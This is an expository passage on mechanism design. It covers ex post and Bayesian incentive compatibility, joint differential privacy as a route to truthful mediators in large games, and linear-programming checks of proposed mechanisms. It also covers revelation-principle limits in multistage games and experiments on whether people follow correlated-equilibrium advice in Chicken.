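The theorem covers outcomes that the designer enforces. Letting players choose their own actions would not help, because a recommendation rule that is ex post incentive compatible stays ex post truthful if the designer enforces the recommendations.

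In other settings, the stronger condition can be met only with outside money. Lamba studies a buyer and a seller who can trade one unit in each period. The buyer's valuation and the seller's cost are private and change over time, and either trader can leave at the start of any period. Efficiency requires trade whenever the valuation exceeds the cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this is generally impossible in a single period without a subsidy, but sufficiently patient traders can achieve it over many periods.

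Lamba proves that, under the Bayesian condition, if an intermediary who never expects to lose money by continuing can organise efficient trade, then some scheme of direct payments between the traders can too. The ex post condition here requires honesty to be optimal for a trader who knows the other's current type. An intermediary can meet it in exactly the same cases as the Bayesian condition, but Lamba reports that direct payments cannot.

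For example, suppose that in each period the valuation is 1 or 0.05 and the cost is 0.95 or 0, independently and with equal probability. The traders value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now. In Lamba's mechanism, each trader pays the intermediary a fee of about 0.225 per period, and the intermediary sets these prices:

| Valuation | Cost | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Intermediary's balance |
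|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | No trade | No trade | 0 |

When they trade, the buyer's price depends only on the seller's cost and the seller's price only on the buyer's valuation, so neither can gain by lying, even knowing the other's type. The intermediary loses an average of 0.20 per period on the trades and collects about 0.45 in fees. Without an intermediary, nobody can cover the 0.90 shortfall when the valuation is 1 and the cost is 0.

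This result also covers only enforced outcomes, where the mechanism carries out the trades and payments and the traders choose only what to report and whether to stay.

### Strong and weak mediators in large games

Kearns and colleagues show that a mediator who only recommends actions can come close to ex post incentive compatibility if the game is large. They call a game λ-large if one player's change of action changes any other player's payoff by at most λ, though it may change the player's own payoff by any amount. For example, if a network has m roads and n drivers, and one more driver on a road changes its delay by at most 1/n, then no driver can change another's travel time by more than m/n.

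A strong mediator can verify the type of anyone who uses it, while a weak mediator has to rely on what people report. For example, an organ-matching service that tests blood types is a strong mediator, and a routing app that asks for destinations is a weak one. Players may decline to use either kind, and those who use it may disobey its recommendations. Neither kind can use payments, and neither needs a prior. Each player's payoff depends only on everyone's actions and the player's own type.

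If the mediator computes an equilibrium of the game described by the reports and recommends it, players may still gain by lying or opting out, as with the routing app, because a single report can change which equilibrium the mediator chooses.

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, give an example in which many people choose between the beach and the mountains. If a share p of them go to the beach, the payoffs are:

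| | Goes to the beach | Goes to the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Beach type | 10p | 5(1 − p) |
| Mountain type | 5p | 10(1 − p) |

Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium whatever the players' types, and so is everyone going to the mountains. Suppose the mediator chooses the beach if fewer than half of the reports are "beach type", and the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain types and 500 beach types, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, everyone goes to the mountains and that player gets 10. If that player opts out instead of lying, the others still go to the mountains, so verifying types would not solve the problem.

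In this example, one person's trip changes anyone else's payoff by at most about 0.01, but a person can gain 5 by sending a false report. A mechanism that followed the majority instead would remove this incentive to lie. But in general, an algorithm that looks for an equilibrium can reach a very different one after a small change in the reports.

### Joint differential privacy

The solution is to limit how much each report can affect the recommendations to everyone else. Let A_-i be the recommendations to all players other than i. A mediator satisfies ε-joint differential privacy if

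P(A_-i is in B | t_i, t_-i) ≤ e^ε · P(A_-i is in B | t_i', t_-i)

for every player i, all reports t_i, t_i' and t_-i, and every set B of recommendations to the others. Opting out counts as a report.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the recommendations to the other drivers cause a traffic jam with probability 20% after one report by driver i. After any other report by driver i, that probability must be between 19.8% and 20.2%. The mediator in the beach example violates the condition for every ε, because one report can change the probability that the mediator sends the others to the beach from 0 to 1.

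Joint differential privacy is a variant of differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people whose data enter a computation. The original condition would also limit how much a player's report can affect that player's own recommendation. This would make most advice useless, since a driver's route has to depend on where the driver is going. The joint version removes this limit and offers some protection against leaks, because even if all the other players compare their recommendations, they learn little about player i's type.

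### From privacy to incentives

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and m and the mediator satisfies ε-joint differential privacy. Suppose also that every profile it recommends is an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game described by the reports, meaning no player can gain more than η by changing only their own action.

Let V(a_-i) be the highest payoff that player i's true type could get against the actions a_-i. Let E[V | r] be its expected value if player i reports r and everyone else is honest and obedient. For any false report t_i' and any rule δ:

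1. After an honest report, the recommended action is always within η of the best one, so U_i(t_i, id | t) ≥ E[V | t_i] − η.
2. V depends only on the others' actions, so privacy gives E[V | t_i] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[V | t_i']. Since e^(−ε) ≥ 1 − ε and V is at most m, it follows that E[V | t_i] ≥ E[V | t_i'] − mε.
3. No use of the advice can beat the best response to what the others actually do, so E[V | t_i'] ≥ U_i(t_i', δ | t).

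Together, these steps give

U_i(t_i', δ | t) − U_i(t_i, id | t) ≤ mε + η.

For any type profile, no player can gain more than mε + η from a lie, disobedience or double deviation. Averaging over profiles gives the same bound for every prior.

Rogers and Roth state the bound as 2mε + η for costs between 0 and m. Applying the privacy inequality directly to costs and using e^ε ≤ 1 + 2ε, which holds when ε is at most 1, gives the factor of 2. Treating m minus the cost as the payoff gives the smaller bound.

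For example, suppose that no trip takes more than 60 minutes, ε is 0.01 and η is 1 minute. The smaller bound implies that no driver can expect to save more than 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 minutes by deviating, while Rogers and Roth's version gives 2.2 minutes. If ε were 0.2, the two bounds would be 13 and 25 minutes, which are too large to rule out worthwhile deviations.

Kearns and colleagues show that the bound becomes η + m(ε + κ + f) when the mediator meets the privacy condition only up to a small extra probability κ on the right-hand side and fails to find an approximate equilibrium with probability f. They write δ for κ and β for f.

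### Finding routes with noisy traffic counts

The designer still needs an algorithm that makes both ε and η small. For congestion games, in which costs depend on how many players use each road or other facility, Rogers and Roth simulate drivers who take turns choosing routes. A simulated driver switches routes whenever switching appears to save at least s. The drivers see only the approximate number of cars on each road, because the algorithm adds random noise to the counts. The mediator then recommends to each real driver the route that their simulated counterpart chose last.

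The history of the noisy counts and a driver's type together determine that driver's recommendation. So if the counts reveal almost nothing about any one report, the recommendations to the other drivers can't reveal much about it either. Rogers and Roth call this the billboard lemma.

A small amount of noise is enough because each driver switches only a few times. Ignoring the noise, each switch lowers a measure of total congestion by at least s. This measure starts at no more than mn, so there are at most mn/s switches in total. After switching, a driver will not switch again until other drivers' moves let them save at least s. Each of those moves adds at most about m/n to the possible saving, so this takes at least about sn/m moves. Each driver therefore switches at most about (mn/s)/(sn/m) = m²/s² times, however many drivers there are. As n grows, the noise needed to hide one driver hardly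 increases, so it becomes small compared with the traffic.

More noise improves privacy but makes the equilibrium less exact. Ignoring constants and logarithms, η is about (m⁴/(nε))^(1/3). Setting ε to about (m/n)^(1/4) makes η and mε both about (m⁵/n)^(1/4). With 10 roads and a million drivers, both are about 0.56, on a scale where a trip costs at most 10. Multiplying the number of drivers by 16 halves both.

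The omitted factors are large, however. With the constants in Kearns and colleagues' proof, the bound for 10 roads and a million drivers is above 10, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 1 only with hundreds of billions of drivers. These are worst-case figures, and drivers may gain much less from lying in practice, but the proof doesn't show this for a city of realistic size.

### Results for three classes of games

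For general large games, Kearns and colleagues simulate players who learn over many rounds. Each player gives more weight to actions that earned higher noisy payoffs in earlier rounds. The learning rule ensures that no player would have gained much on average by replacing every use of one action with another. This is approximately the obedience condition, so the mediator obtains an approximate correlated equilibrium by picking a round at random and drawing actions from it.

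*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, by Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, studies games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own type and action and on d totals to which everyone's actions contribute. For example, an investor's payoff may depend on other investors only through the net demand for each stock. Its algorithm searches a grid of possible totals for values that players could produce by choosing nearly best responses to them, then selects one of the resulting equilibria.

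The table gives the largest possible gain from deviating, without constants and logarithms, when each player's influence on the others is of order 1/n:

| Games | Mediator | Recommended play | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large games with k actions per player, payoffs from 0 to 1 | Strong | Approximate correlated equilibrium | √k / n^(1/4) |
| Congestion games with m roads, costs from 0 to m | Weak | Approximate Nash equilibrium | (m⁵/n)^(1/4) |
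| Aggregative games with d totals, payoffs from −1 to 1 | Weak | Approximate Nash equilibrium | √d / n^(1/3) |

All three results cover recommended actions. Cummings and colleagues' mediator can also select a nearly optimal equilibrium for a chosen linear objective, while the other two find an equilibrium but don't let the designer choose which one. The mediator's running time grows exponentially with d, the number of totals players care about, so it is practical only when d is small.

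### Why a weak mediator needs a Nash equilibrium

The mediator for general large games has to verify types because it recommends a correlated equilibrium. The first step of the proof compares the recommended action with the best response to what the others actually do, but a correlated equilibrium guarantees only that the recommended action is a best response given what the player can infer from the recommendation. Joint differential privacy doesn't provide the stronger guarantee, because it doesn't limit how much a player's own recommendation reveals about the others' actions.

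In the earlier example, the other player's recommendation doesn't depend on whether the social player claims to be antisocial. So ε is 0, but the social player still gains from the double deviation. Kearns and colleagues note that the problem remains in a large game if the social player wants to join the majority.

If the mediator can verify types, a player can deviate only by disobeying after an honest report or by opting out. The correlated equilibrium limits the gain from disobeying to η. A player who opts out gets no advice and has to choose a fixed action. Privacy ensures that this action earns at most mε more than it would have if the player had opted in and ignored the advice. The gain from either deviation is therefore again at most mε + η.

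### Limits of the approximate approach

The large-game theorems do not help with small groups, such as two competing firms. They also assume that a player's type affects only that player's own payoff. In the In-Out game, player 1 needs advice that depends on player 2's type, and joint differential privacy suppresses this kind of influence.

The gain from deviating can't always be zero, even in large games. Kearns and colleagues show this with versions of the earlier example in which one player wants to avoid another. They also prove that in general games with n players and two actions each, no algorithm with a useful level of joint differential privacy can guarantee an equilibrium error much below 1/√(n log n). If one could, it could be used to answer many questions about a private database more accurately than differential privacy allows. A designer who wants smaller errors would need a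 different method or additional assumptions about the game.

The bound also assumes that everyone except the deviating player is honest and obedient. If many players each deviate for a small gain, their combined effect on traffic or prices may be large, and the theorem doesn't limit it.

Choosing a good equilibrium is a separate difficulty. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Barman and Ligett that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium in general games with any meaningful guarantee on the players' total payoff. But in some classes of games, including many models of traffic, every approximate correlated equilibrium achieves a substantial share of the best possible total payoff. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether weak mediators exist for all large games.

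## Checking a proposed mechanism, in one round and in several

To check a finite one-round mechanism, a designer looks for each player's best deviation while everyone else is honest and obedient. The best rule δ takes the best action after each recommendation, so there is no need to try every rule. Let

W_i(t_i, t_i', a_i, b) = Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · μ(a_i, a_-i | t_i', t_-i, ω) · u_i(b, a_-i, t, ω),

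where the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a_-i. This is what a player of type t_i who reports t_i' gets from taking action b after hearing a_i, multiplied by the probability of hearing a_i. The check then has five steps:

1. Choose a player, a true type t_i and a report t_i', which may be the true type.
2. For each recommendation a_i, compute W_i for every action b, and note the highest value and the action that gives it.
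3. Add up the highest values. The total is the most that type t_i can get after reporting t_i'.
4. Subtract the payoff from honesty and obedience, which is the sum of W_i(t_i, t_i, a_i, a_i) over a_i.
5. Repeat for all players, types and reports, and find the largest difference.

The largest difference is never negative, because the check includes the plan of being honest and obedient. If it is zero, the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. Otherwise, the report and the actions noted in step 2 describe the most profitable deviation. The size of the gain is also worth reporting, since a deviation that saves one second of driving time matters less than one that saves ten minutes.

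If the mechanism charges for its advice, the designer subtracts the expected payment for each report. If players can refuse to take part, refusal counts as one more report, after which the player hears nothing and picks an action. To check the ex post conditions, the designer repeats the same steps for each type profile, holding the others' types fixed.

### An app for car owners

Suppose an app can read a car's sensors and knows whether a fault is minor or serious, which are equally likely. The owner can drive on, add oil or go to the garage. The owner's type is either "flexible" or "needs the car today", and the payoffs are:

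| | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4 | 0 |
| Add oil | 3 | 1 |
| Go to the garage | 0 | 4 if flexible, 0 if the owner needs the car |

If the fault is minor, the app tells everyone to drive on. If the fault is serious, it tells owners to add oil when they report needing the car. When they report being flexible, it sends only half of them to a garage, because the garages are busy, and tells the other half to drive on.

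Consider a flexible owner who claims to need the car. This owner hears "add oil" only if the fault is serious, which happens half the time. W_i is then 0 for driving on, 0.5 for adding oil and 2 for going to the garage, so the best response is to disobey. The full check gives:

| Owner | Report | Best use of the advice | Payoff | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | Obey | 3.00 | 0 |
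| Flexible | Needs the car | Go to the garage when told to add oil | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Needs the car | Needs the car | Obey | 2.50 | 0 |
| Needs the car | Flexible | Add oil when told to go to the garage | 2.25 | −0.25 |

The largest gain is 1.00, from a double deviation (lying and then disobeying). Checking honesty and obedience separately would not have revealed it, because honest owners want to obey and a flexible owner who lies and then obeys gets only 2.50.

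If the mechanism is available only as a program, the designer can estimate the same quantities by drawing types and states from the prior and running the program many times with each report. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the designer should take the deviation with the largest estimated gain and estimate that gain again on fresh draws.

### Finding the best mechanism by linear programming

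When the designer is still choosing the mechanism, the recommendation probabilities μ are the unknowns. The prior and the payoffs are fixed, so W_i is a weighted sum of the probabilities in μ. For each report and rule δ, the incentive condition compares two such sums, so it is linear in μ. If the designer's goal is also an expected payoff, finding the best mechanism is a linear program. Its other constraints are that the recommendation probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1 for each combination of reports and state.

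Written this way, the program has one inequality for each combination of true type, reported type and rule δ. With one player, 3 types and 4 actions, there are 9 pairs of true and reported types and 4⁴ = 256 rules, which makes 2,304 inequalities. Three of them hold trivially because they compare honest, obedient behavior with itself.

Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024), in *Persuading a Credible Agent*, show how to shorten the list. They add a variable z(t_i, t_i', a_i) for the best payoff after each recommendation and require

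- z(t_i, t_i', a_i) ≥ W_i(t_i, t_i', a_i, b) for every action b;
- Σ W_i(t_i, t_i, a_i, a_i) ≥ Σ z(t_i, t_i', a_i), with both sums over a_i.

The first line makes z at least as large as the payoff from the best action, so the second line rules out every deviation. Conversely, if a mechanism is incentive compatible, setting each z equal to the payoff from the best action satisfies both lines. With 3 types and 4 actions, the first line gives 9 · 4 · 4 = 144 inequalities and the second gives 9, or 153 in total, and this formulation adds 36 variables. With 10 actions, it reduces the number of inequalities from 90 billion to 909.

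In the car example, suppose that half the owners need the car and that the operator wants to maximize the owners' average payoff minus 4.5 for each garage visit. If the app knew the owners' types, it would reveal serious faults only to those who need the car, for a score of 2.25. If it has to ask owners their types, the best mechanism reveals serious faults to everyone and scores 2.125. The original plan would score about 2.19 if owners were honest and obedient. But flexible owners lie, so every owner with a serious fault goes to the garage and the score is again 2.125. If the operator subtracted more than 5 for each visit, the app would do best to tell owners nothing, because it cannot warn one type without giving the other the same information.

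The reformulation does not help when there are many players. With 10 players who each have 3 types and 4 actions, a mechanism has 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) recommendation probabilities for each state.

Gan, Ghosh and Teh also study agents who must keep up a lie by acting as the reported type would, for example to protect their reputation. A flexible car owner who claimed to need the car would then have to add oil. For such agents, the condition splits into separate truthfulness and obedience constraints. But the revelation principle no longer holds, and the best incentive compatible mechanism can be arbitrarily worse than one under which agents lie. Finding even an approximately optimal mechanism that asks for a type and then gives advice is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable again if the designer can also send a signal before asking for the type and ask a preliminary question whose answer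 does not bind the agent.

### When simpler mechanisms are harder to optimize

In Myerson's original linear program, the principal chooses from a finite list of actions. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the program to a principal who chooses a strategy x from any closed convex set, such as all possible pay schemes. The single agent has finitely many types and actions, and the agent's payoff is linear in x apart from a constant. The principal's payoff is concave in x.

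The principal needs at most one strategy for each combination of reported type and recommended action. If a mechanism mixes several, the principal can replace them with their average. An honest agent's payoff stays the same because it is linear in the strategy. A liar gains no more than before, since they can no longer adapt their action to the particular strategy drawn. The principal's payoff cannot fall because it is concave in the strategy.

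The remaining problem contains products of two unknowns, the probability π of each recommendation and the strategy x that accompanies it. Treating each product π · x as a single variable makes the problem convex. The paper proves that an algorithm can then find the best mechanism in time polynomial in the numbers of types and actions and the dimension of x. Some contract problems have no exact optimum, because the principal can always do slightly better by making larger payments less often. In those cases, the algorithm gets as close to the upper limit on the payoff as the designer likes.

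Restricting the principal to simpler mechanisms usually makes the problem harder. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in every case unless P = NP.

| Problem | Hard | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an agent with hidden type and effort | One contract for everyone, or one fixed contract per type | A menu that can randomise between contracts and recommends an action with each |
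| Advising an agent with a hidden type | The same information for every type | Advice that depends on the reported type |
| Committing to a strategy before the other player moves | One strategy for everyone, or one per type | A random choice of strategy for each type, with a recommended reply |

Gan, Han and colleagues prove a stronger result for commitment with one strategy per type. With n types, guaranteeing even a fraction 1/n^(1−ε) of the best payoff is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. They also show that when the principal can first pay to learn about the agent's type, for example through interviews, choosing what to learn can be hard too.

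These results are about finding the best mechanism. Once a designer has proposed a contract or a menu, the five-step check is still quick.

### Deviations that span several rounds

In a mechanism with several rounds, players typically observe something new in each round, report it together with their last action, receive a recommendation and act. The basic condition is still that a player who is honest and obedient throughout does at least as well on average as under any other plan. A plan can now combine deviations in different rounds, for example a lie in one round and disobedience three rounds later.

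If the others are honest and obedient, each player faces a single-person decision problem, which the designer can solve backwards. The designer first finds the best last-round action after every possible history of observations, reports, recommendations and actions. The values of these actions determine the best report in that round, then the best action in the round before, and so on back to the start. The mechanism passes if no player's best expected payoff at the start exceeds their payoff from honesty and obedience. With 3 possible observations and 4 actions per round, each round multiplies the number of histories by at least 3 · 3 · 4 · 4 = 144, so three rounds produce at least 144³, or about 3 million.

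Kwon (2017) warns in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard* that, when actions are hidden, it is not always enough to check only plans that deviate in one round and are honest and obedient afterwards. Suppose a mechanism recommends that a worker train in round 1, at a cost of 2, and take a hard task in round 2. The hard task is worth 5 to a trained worker and 1 to an untrained one, while an easy task is worth 4 to either.

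| Round 1 | Round 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | Hard task | 3 |
| Trains | Easy task | 2 |
| Skips training | Hard task | 1 |
| Skips training | Easy task | 4 |

Each deviation alone lowers the payoff, but the two together raise it by 1. The shortcut would find the problem if the mechanism asked workers before round 2 whether they had trained, then recommended the easy task to those who had not. In that case, a worker who skipped training and was then honest and obedient would get 4.

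Kwon proves that the shortcut works if agents observe the state that matters for payoffs and past actions affect neither later outcomes nor how the state changes. It also works if past actions matter only through the current state, as in the training example once the worker reports whether they trained. For agents who do not observe the state, Kwon also shows that the shortcut works if their beliefs can be ranked from pessimistic to optimistic and the benefit of higher actions rises with the state.

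### What players must do after a surprise

Because the basic condition ignores events of probability zero, a mechanism with several rounds can rely on threats that it never has to carry out.

Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, give an example in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first:

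| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

B is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so without a mediator the outcome is (B, R). Suppose a mediator can see player 1's action. It recommends T or B with equal probability, and then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. Player 1 follows the advice to play T because switching to B would lead to R and lower the payoff from 2 to 1. When player 2 hears L, player 2 thinks T and B are equally likely and expects a payoff of 1 from either action. The average payoffs are 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and no information structure can give player 1 more.

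If both players obey, player 2 is never told to play R. If player 2 were told to, R would be a best reply as long as player 2 believed that player 1 had played B with probability at least one half, so the threat is credible. But suppose player 2 had another action that gave both players −10. A check that only averages payoffs from the start would also accept a plan that threatened player 1 with this action, although player 2 would never want to take it.

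If the mediator has to ask player 1 what they did, the plan fails, because player 1 can play B after hearing T and then report T. Makris and Renou (2018) point out in *Information design in multi-stage games* that (B, R) is then the only possible outcome. This earlier version of their paper also defines a sequential Bayes correlated equilibrium, for a mediator who sees all states, signals and actions. It requires players to want to obey even after they or someone else has disobeyed. The basic Bayes correlated equilibrium requires obedience only from players who have always obeyed and who expect the same of others.

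When the mediator relies on reports, the corresponding concept is the sequential communication equilibrium that Myerson introduced in *Multistage Games with Communication*. It differs from an ordinary communication equilibrium in what it requires of players after something has gone wrong:

| What has happened to the player | Communication equilibrium | Sequential communication equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
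| Nothing that honesty and obedience by everyone couldn't explain | Honesty and obedience | Honesty and obedience |
| An event that reveals somebody else's deviation or a mistake by the mediator | No requirement | Honesty and obedience |
| The player disobeyed but has always reported honestly | No requirement | Honesty and obedience |
| The player lied | No requirement | No requirement |

Players who have disobeyed can tell the mediator what they did, so it can give them suitable advice. As in a one-round mechanism, players who have lied need not want to obey, as long as no lie makes them better off. Robert Townsend proposed in 1988 that players report their whole history again in every round, so that those who had lied could admit it and be honest from then on. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that this makes no new outcomes possible.

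Myerson also gives a way to check the sequential condition without working out what everyone believes after every surprise. An action is codominated if no belief could make it worth taking, given the player's own information and the assumption that others will avoid codominated actions later. The action that gives both players −10 is an example. Myerson proves that an outcome is possible in a sequential communication equilibrium exactly when some communication equilibrium produces it without ever recommending a codominated action, even after a deviation. A designer can therefore rule out recommending codominated actions and then check incentives from the start of the game.

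### Where the revelation principle fails

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, restricts players' beliefs further. Each player's choices must be optimal after every history, given that player's beliefs. The beliefs must also be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players independently make every possible mistake with small probabilities that shrink to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that under this requirement, a mechanism that only asks for private information and recommends actions may not be enough.

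In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and C is always a bad choice. Player 1 then privately sees a signal, which is n or p with equal probability. The mediator takes an action, A or B. Player 2 then learns whether the mediator's action matched player 1's and decides whether to punish player 1. Player 1 gains 1 from a mismatch if they chose A or B, and loses 1 if punished. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless player 1 chose C and saw p, in which case player 2 loses nothing.

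The mediator wants to take the same action as player 1 every time, with both taking A half the time and B half the time, and without any punishment. It can recommend A or B to player 1 at random, take the same action itself and tell player 2 to punish any mismatch. Player 1 then gains nothing by disobeying. But player 2 will punish only if certain that player 1 chose C and saw p.

In a direct mechanism, player 2 cannot reasonably be certain of this. Player 1 would never obey a recommendation to take C, so C can occur only by mistake, after the mediator has recommended A or B. Player 1 would then send whichever report made punishment least likely, whether the signal was n or p. Player 2 would therefore learn nothing about the signal from an order to punish, and would think p only 50% likely even if certain that player 1 had taken C.

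One extra message solves the problem. The mediator can give player 1 a "free pass", a promise to ignore player 1's reports, which leaves player 1 no reason to hide a choice of C or the signal. The mediator never sends this message in equilibrium but might send it by mistake. Player 2 can then explain an order to punish by three mistakes: the mediator gave a free pass, player 1 chose C and honestly reported C and p, and the mediator broke its promise. If each mistake has probability 1/k, all three happen with a probability of order 1/k³. Sugaya and Wolitzky assign a probability of only 1/k⁴ to mistakes by a player without a free pass. As k grows, the free pass becomes by far the more likely explanation, so player 2 is willing to punish.

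Their main theorem shows that one extra message per player in each round is always enough. It also shows that the outcomes possible in sequential equilibrium with any system of messages are exactly those that pass Myerson's test. A designer can therefore find the best outcome by considering only direct mechanisms, but may need the extra message to achieve it.

For some games, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a direct mechanism is also enough to carry out the outcome:

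- games with a single player besides the mediator;
- games in which players only report and the mediator chooses the outcome;
- games in which no player can ever be sure that another has deviated.

In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a planner persuades successive users to try new options. The revelation principle holds there because of the model's special features, especially that users don't affect each other's payoffs. If commuters chose routes repeatedly and slowed each other down, a direct mechanism might not be enough.

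The theorem depends on players being able to attribute a surprise to a mistake by the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* assumes instead that the mediator never errs, so a player who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. This assumption may suit a well-tested program better than a human mediator. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that some outcomes that pass Myerson's test cannot be achieved with any system of messages if the mediator never errs.

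### Deciding when to ask for evidence

A two-period model of medical testing shows how hidden actions and hidden reports combine over time. In the United States, a liver patient's priority for a transplant depends on a score based on laboratory results. Transplant centres must renew the scores of the sickest patients every seven days, and those of other groups every month, every three months or every year. They may also send updates in between. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites research showing that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it.

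In their model, a planner must approve or reject a request at the end of period 2. Approval is right if the state in that period is 1 and wrong if it is 0. The agent wants approval in either case. In each period, the agent can pay for a test that reveals the current state, but may also learn it for free. The agent can hide evidence but not fake it. The planner cannot use payments, but commits to a rule for when to request tests and how to decide. Obedience means testing exactly when the planner asks, and truthfulness means disclosing all results.

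Suppose the state is 1 in period 1 with probability 0.8 and stays the same in period 2 with probability 0.8. An agent who doesn't test learns the state half the time. A test lowers the agent's and the planner's payoffs by 0.12 each. Approval adds 1 to the agent's payoff, and a correct decision adds 1 to the planner's.

If the planner could rely on the agent, it would request a test only in period 2, and only if it had received no evidence in period 1. It would decide according to the latest result and reject an agent who failed to provide a requested test. Under this rule, the agent's options include:

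| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Tests only when asked and discloses everything | 0.65 |
| Tests in period 1 without being asked, then discloses everything | 0.62 |
| Tests only when asked, but hides bad results in period 2 | 0.69 |
| Tests only in period 1, without being asked, and discloses only good results | 0.70 |

The agent gains from the unrequested test only if it also hides bad news. After a good result in period 1, the planner won't ask for another test and will approve the request unless it receives bad evidence, which the agent can hide. The planner would decide correctly 95% of the time with an honest and obedient agent, but 82% of the time under the most profitable of these deviations.

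Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that the best rule without randomisation asks for a test in period 2 after a good result or no result in period 1, but not after a bad one. It approves the request only if the agent provides a good result in period 2. An early good result no longer lets the agent avoid the later test, so testing early without being asked wastes money. The agent tests only when asked and discloses everything, and the planner decides correctly 99% of the time. The planner's payoff, net of its testing costs, is 0.88, compared with 0.89 if the agent could be trusted and 0.70 under the original rule with the deviation.

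## Whether people report honestly and follow recommendations in experiments

Even if honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, people may play a different one, as when the two drivers ignore the coin-tossing app. *Coordination via correlation*, an experimental study, points out that advice makes better outcomes possible but also adds equilibria, which makes coordination harder. People may also fail to comply when an incentive condition holds with equality, because they are then indifferent between complying and deviating. The best mechanism often has such conditions, since a designer can usually improve the outcome by using up any slack.

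### Advice in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to insist or to yield. Insisting is best if the other player yields, but it is worst for both if both insist. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, and Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, paid people to play versions of this game with private recommendations:

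| | Payoffs in the 2007 experiment | Payoffs in the 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 3 each | 0 each |
| One insists and the other yields | 48 and 9 | 9 and 3 |
| Both yield | 39 each | 7 each |

In the 2007 experiment, with probability 0.25, both players were advised to yield. Otherwise, one player, chosen at random, was advised to insist and the other to yield. If both follow the advice, each player's expected payoff is about 31.1, compared with 28.5 if a coin toss decides who insists. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed roughly 80% of the recommendations in the main treatment.

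Under this advice, a player told to yield has no strict incentive to obey. There is a 60% chance that the other player was told to insist, so if the other player obeys, yielding and insisting both have an average payoff of 21. If each recommendation had a 10% chance of being disobeyed, the other player would insist only 58% of the time, and the average payoff would be 21.9 from insisting and 21.6 from yielding.

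Cason and Sharma also had people play against computer programs that always obeyed, and these people played the correlated equilibrium. They did so even when another person received the program's earnings, so concern for the other player's payoff does not explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma attribute the disobedience to uncertainty about what other people expected and would do. A player told to yield was still indifferent between obeying and disobeying when facing an obedient program, so indifference did not prevent compliance once that uncertainty was gone.

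### Advice that is not an equilibrium or pays badly

Duffy and Feltovich varied the advice itself. Their 192 participants each played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents, and knew the probabilities behind the recommendations. Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice:

| Advice | Both insist | One insists | Both yield | Payoff if both obey | "Insist" followed | "Yield" followed |
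|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 56.7% | 77.7% |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.80 | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| Very good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.80 | 51.1% | 60.8% |

The game also has an equilibrium in which each player insists with probability 40% regardless of the advice, for an expected payoff of 5.4. Players in this equilibrium would follow advice to insist 40% of the time and advice to yield 60% of the time by chance, so only compliance above these rates suggests that the advice matters.

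The "very good" advice is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield expects 8 from insisting and only 6.56 from yielding if the other player obeys. Duffy and Feltovich used this treatment to test whether people would follow any advice that promised high payoffs or seemed to come from the experimenter, and found that they would not. Outcomes did not differ significantly from those without advice, and in the last five rounds people followed only 23% of the recommendations to insist and 54% of those to yield.

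The "bad" advice satisfies obedience but pays less than ignoring it. Over all 20 rounds, compliance was not significantly above the chance rates. The size of the margin does not explain this by itself, since a player told to yield loses 3 by insisting if the other player obeys, compared with only 0.5 under the good advice. But many players did not obey. The observed compliance rates imply these average losses from disobeying:

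| Recommendation | Loss if the other player always obeys | Loss at the observed compliance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, "insist" | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Good advice, "yield" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash advice, "insist" | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Nash advice, "yield" | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Bad advice, "insist" | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bad advice, "yield" | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Subjects still gained by obeying the good and Nash advice even though others sometimes disobeyed, but most of the incentive to obey the bad advice disappeared. A designer should therefore compute how much a person gains by obeying when others disobey as often as expected, as well as when everyone else obeys.

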